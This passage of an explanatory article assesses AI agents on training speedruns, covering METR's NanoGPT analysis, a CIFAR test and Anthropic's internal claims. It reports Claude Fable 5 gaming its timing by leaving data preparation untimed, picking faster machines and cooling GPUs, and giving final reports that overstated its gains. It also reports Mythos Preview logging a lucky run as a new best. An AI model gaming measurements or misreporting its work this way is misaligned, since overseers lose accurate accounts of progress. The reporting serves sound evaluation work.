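These factors multiply to roughly the total of 31x. Most of the progress therefore came from updating the program with techniques other researchers already had. METR also judged that changes requiring little or moderate insight accounted for about 21x, which leaves about 1.5x for deeper ideas. A METR researcher made these judgments with help from Claude Code, and other people might classify the changes differently.

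METR gives no separate figure for kernels. Changes to the model's design dominated the early records, followed by changes to attention and to how work was divided between GPUs. Work on kernels and on the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights, became more common in the later records, after most of the speedup had already happened. In a second analysis, METR found that the records from number 19 onward cut the remaining time by 57%, a 2.3x speedup, with no single record contributing more than 8%.

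Kernels written for the competition therefore probably account for less than 2.3x of the 31x, since the later records also included many other changes. Kernels from elsewhere helped earlier. For Record 12, the contributor mostly just adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates fused attention kernels, and got a 30% speedup.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person:

| Agent | Record | Change |
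|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | 32 | Better coordination between GPUs, and a change to connections between layers |
| Locus | 60 | A fused kernel for calculating the error |
| Aster | 69 | Better memory access in kernels |
| Station | 72 | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training |

Two of the four are kernel changes. Station also found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

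METR rated none of the four as deep. But they looked much like other recent records, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The public history doesn't show how much the human partners directed each agent, how many failed attempts came first, or how much computing they took.

### Agents on a program that people had already tuned

METR ran its own agents on record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. It tried six models and gave each run up to five days and $10,000 for model fees and GPU time. Each agent could use 32 H100s to run experiments in parallel.

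Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore reran every reported improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

METR asked the competition's maintainer whether each change would be acceptable as part of a record. These are the larger ones:

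| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Fewer training steps, with a larger share on long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Accept |
| Opus 4.8 | Attention limited to nearer tokens in the last stage | 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the planned end until the target is reached | 0.55% | Reject |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights over time | 0.5% | Accept |
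| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the network near the target | 0.5% | Reject |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training data | 0.4% | Accept |

The estimates come from the agents' intermediate scores, so they add up to more than the gains METR confirmed. The maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's total gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

Faster data loading was the only gain in the table that came from running the same training calculation more efficiently. GPT-5.5 found it by examining how long each training step took, and the maintainer called it the "coolest one" of the batch. The other changes altered the training method, and some were closely tied to this competition. For example, GPT-5.5's program froze part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target. That saves time because the run is about to stop, and it would be useless in a run that doesn't stop at an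 exact target.

METR compared the agents with people by cost. It used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model to calculate that a 1% improvement now takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for a 4% improvement by people, compared with the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 achieved. But METR estimates that Opus 4.8 was better value than a person for budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 for budgets up to about $2,300.

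These break-even points depend heavily on the human cost, which METR regards as very uncertain. If a 1% improvement cost $1,000 in human labor, Opus 4.8's break-even point would fall to $120. At $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. Most of the agents' cost was also GPU time, which METR thinks the agents used inefficiently, while the human figure covers only labor.

METR estimates that each 1% improvement before record 19 of the speedrun cost only about $200 in labor, because contributors were mostly applying known techniques. The cost then rose about twelvefold. It has stayed fairly steady since, even as the training time halved, so the speedrun has not obviously reached a limit.

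Newer models may do better. According to METR's findings, which Anthropic published, Mythos 5.1 performed "markedly better" than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on a restricted version of the speedrun. METR gave no score and thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models on similar tasks. It also found Mythos 5.1 weaker than experts at open-ended work that requires research judgment, and suspected that skill at tasks like the speedrun alone is not enough to speed up AI research drastically.

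### Real and false speedups on CIFAR

In July 2026, researchers tested three models on the CIFAR speedrun, a similar competition with much shorter runs. Entrants race to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, using a single A100 GPU. Hiverge, whose agent also contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun, held the record of 1.98 seconds. Each model had five attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

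Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, beat the record. Its main change was to train first on pictures shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, then on 28 by 28, and finally on full-size pictures. A 24-by-24 picture has 56% as many pixels, so the early steps take much less compute. Training needs slightly more steps overall but still finishes sooner. The technique was already common for larger pictures, but no public CIFAR record had used it. Fable also made low-level improvements, such as fusing operations in the optimizer.

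Some of Fable's other changes only affected the measurement. To separate them from the real gains, the researchers audited its best solution and ran it 200 times:

| Version | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Previous record | 1.978 |
| Fable's solution with all its work timed | 1.828 |
| Data preparation left out of the timing | 1.766 |
| Faster machines selected as well | 1.726 |

The real saving was 0.150 seconds, or 7.6%, a speedup of 1.08x. Leaving out the data preparation and selecting faster machines would have removed another 0.102 seconds, about 40% of the apparent saving, without making the training any more efficient. Fable's program also waited 60 untimed seconds before each run to let the GPU cool, which made the timed part about 0.009 seconds faster.

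The gain measured during the search was even larger, at 22%. That figure combined real improvements with specification gaming (also called reward hacking) and with noise, since the test timed each version only 4 to 16 times. Without the audit, Fable's progress would have looked nearly three times as large as it was.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. When the researchers gave them an older solution that took 2.59 seconds, both models improved it by about 23%. But the researchers had lengthened that solution's training schedule so that it would reliably reach 94%, and most of the gain came from shortening the schedule again.

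Fable's own accounts did not reliably explain where its gains came from. In one attempt where Fable never found the idea of shrinking the pictures, its final report described going from a 12-second program to one that took 1.88 seconds. But the starting program took about 2.17 seconds in that test and already used several of the techniques in the report.

### Claimed gains inside Anthropic

Similar problems with credit arose when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports several early claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. On closer examination, each contribution was real but smaller or different than people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full history of the work made it unclear who deserved credit.

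Anthropic examined only claims of success, so this evidence is of little use for judging contributions that people overlooked. The details are also private. Still, the company had a commercial reason to promote its model's achievements, so its report that they proved smaller when examined is more credible.

The system card also describes a case where Mythos Preview treated a lucky measurement as an improvement. After finishing a performance task, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a better measurement. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded one run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. That run was 1.4% faster, a difference almost as large as Opus 4.8's confirmed gain on the NanoGPT speedrun. It was also about two standard deviations faster than average. If the timings followed a normal distribution, 160 repeats of the same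 code would produce three or four results that good by chance.

Help with individual tasks does not speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and faster programming doesn't provide more of it. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through productivity gains would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one. METR later suspected that even the fourfold figure was too high.

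### From small programs to a frontier run

A frontier training run can't get a speedup like 52x unless the calculation itself changes. A program that becomes 52 times as fast while doing the same arithmetic at the same precision must have started at less than 2% of the hardware's peak. Under the same conditions, the maximum speedup was about 4.8x for Beam's training run and 1.8x for the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of the imported techniques that sped up NanoGPT wouldn't help a frontier company either, because they brought NanoGPT up to date with existing research.

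Small and large programs also spend their time differently. The NanoGPT program that METR's agents started from takes about 1,500 steps in 85.6 seconds, or 57 milliseconds per step. GPT-5.5's faster data loading saved 0.4%, which is about 0.23 milliseconds per step. If a larger run took ten seconds per step, the same saving would be only 0.002%. Larger runs also have bottlenecks, such as communication among thousands of chips, that an agent has little chance to improve by working on a program that runs on eight GPUs.

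Changes to the training method that help a small model may not help a large one. The NanoGPT maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models. But some discoveries do transfer. Muon, an optimizer that contributors developed for the speedrun's third record, later helped to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR cites research suggesting that the most valuable innovations are those whose benefits grow with model size, but a short competition on one small model can't identify them.

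Checking a change also takes far more time and money at full scale. Forty NanoGPT runs of 85.6 seconds take less than an hour. Forty repeats of Beam's 21.9-day main run would take about 2.4 years on the same cluster. Companies therefore test ideas on smaller models first, but METR notes that the full effect of a new pretraining method may not be clear until millions of dollars have been spent on computing. Agents are strongest where they get quick and frequent feedback, so the slow checks at full scale remove part of their advantage.

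Kernels are easier to test than training methods, because a company can time them at the exact sizes its large run uses and compare their outputs with those of the old kernels. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by working on production code in this way. A 1% saving on a hypothetical $100 million training run would be worth $1 million, or 100 times the maximum budget of one of METR's agents.
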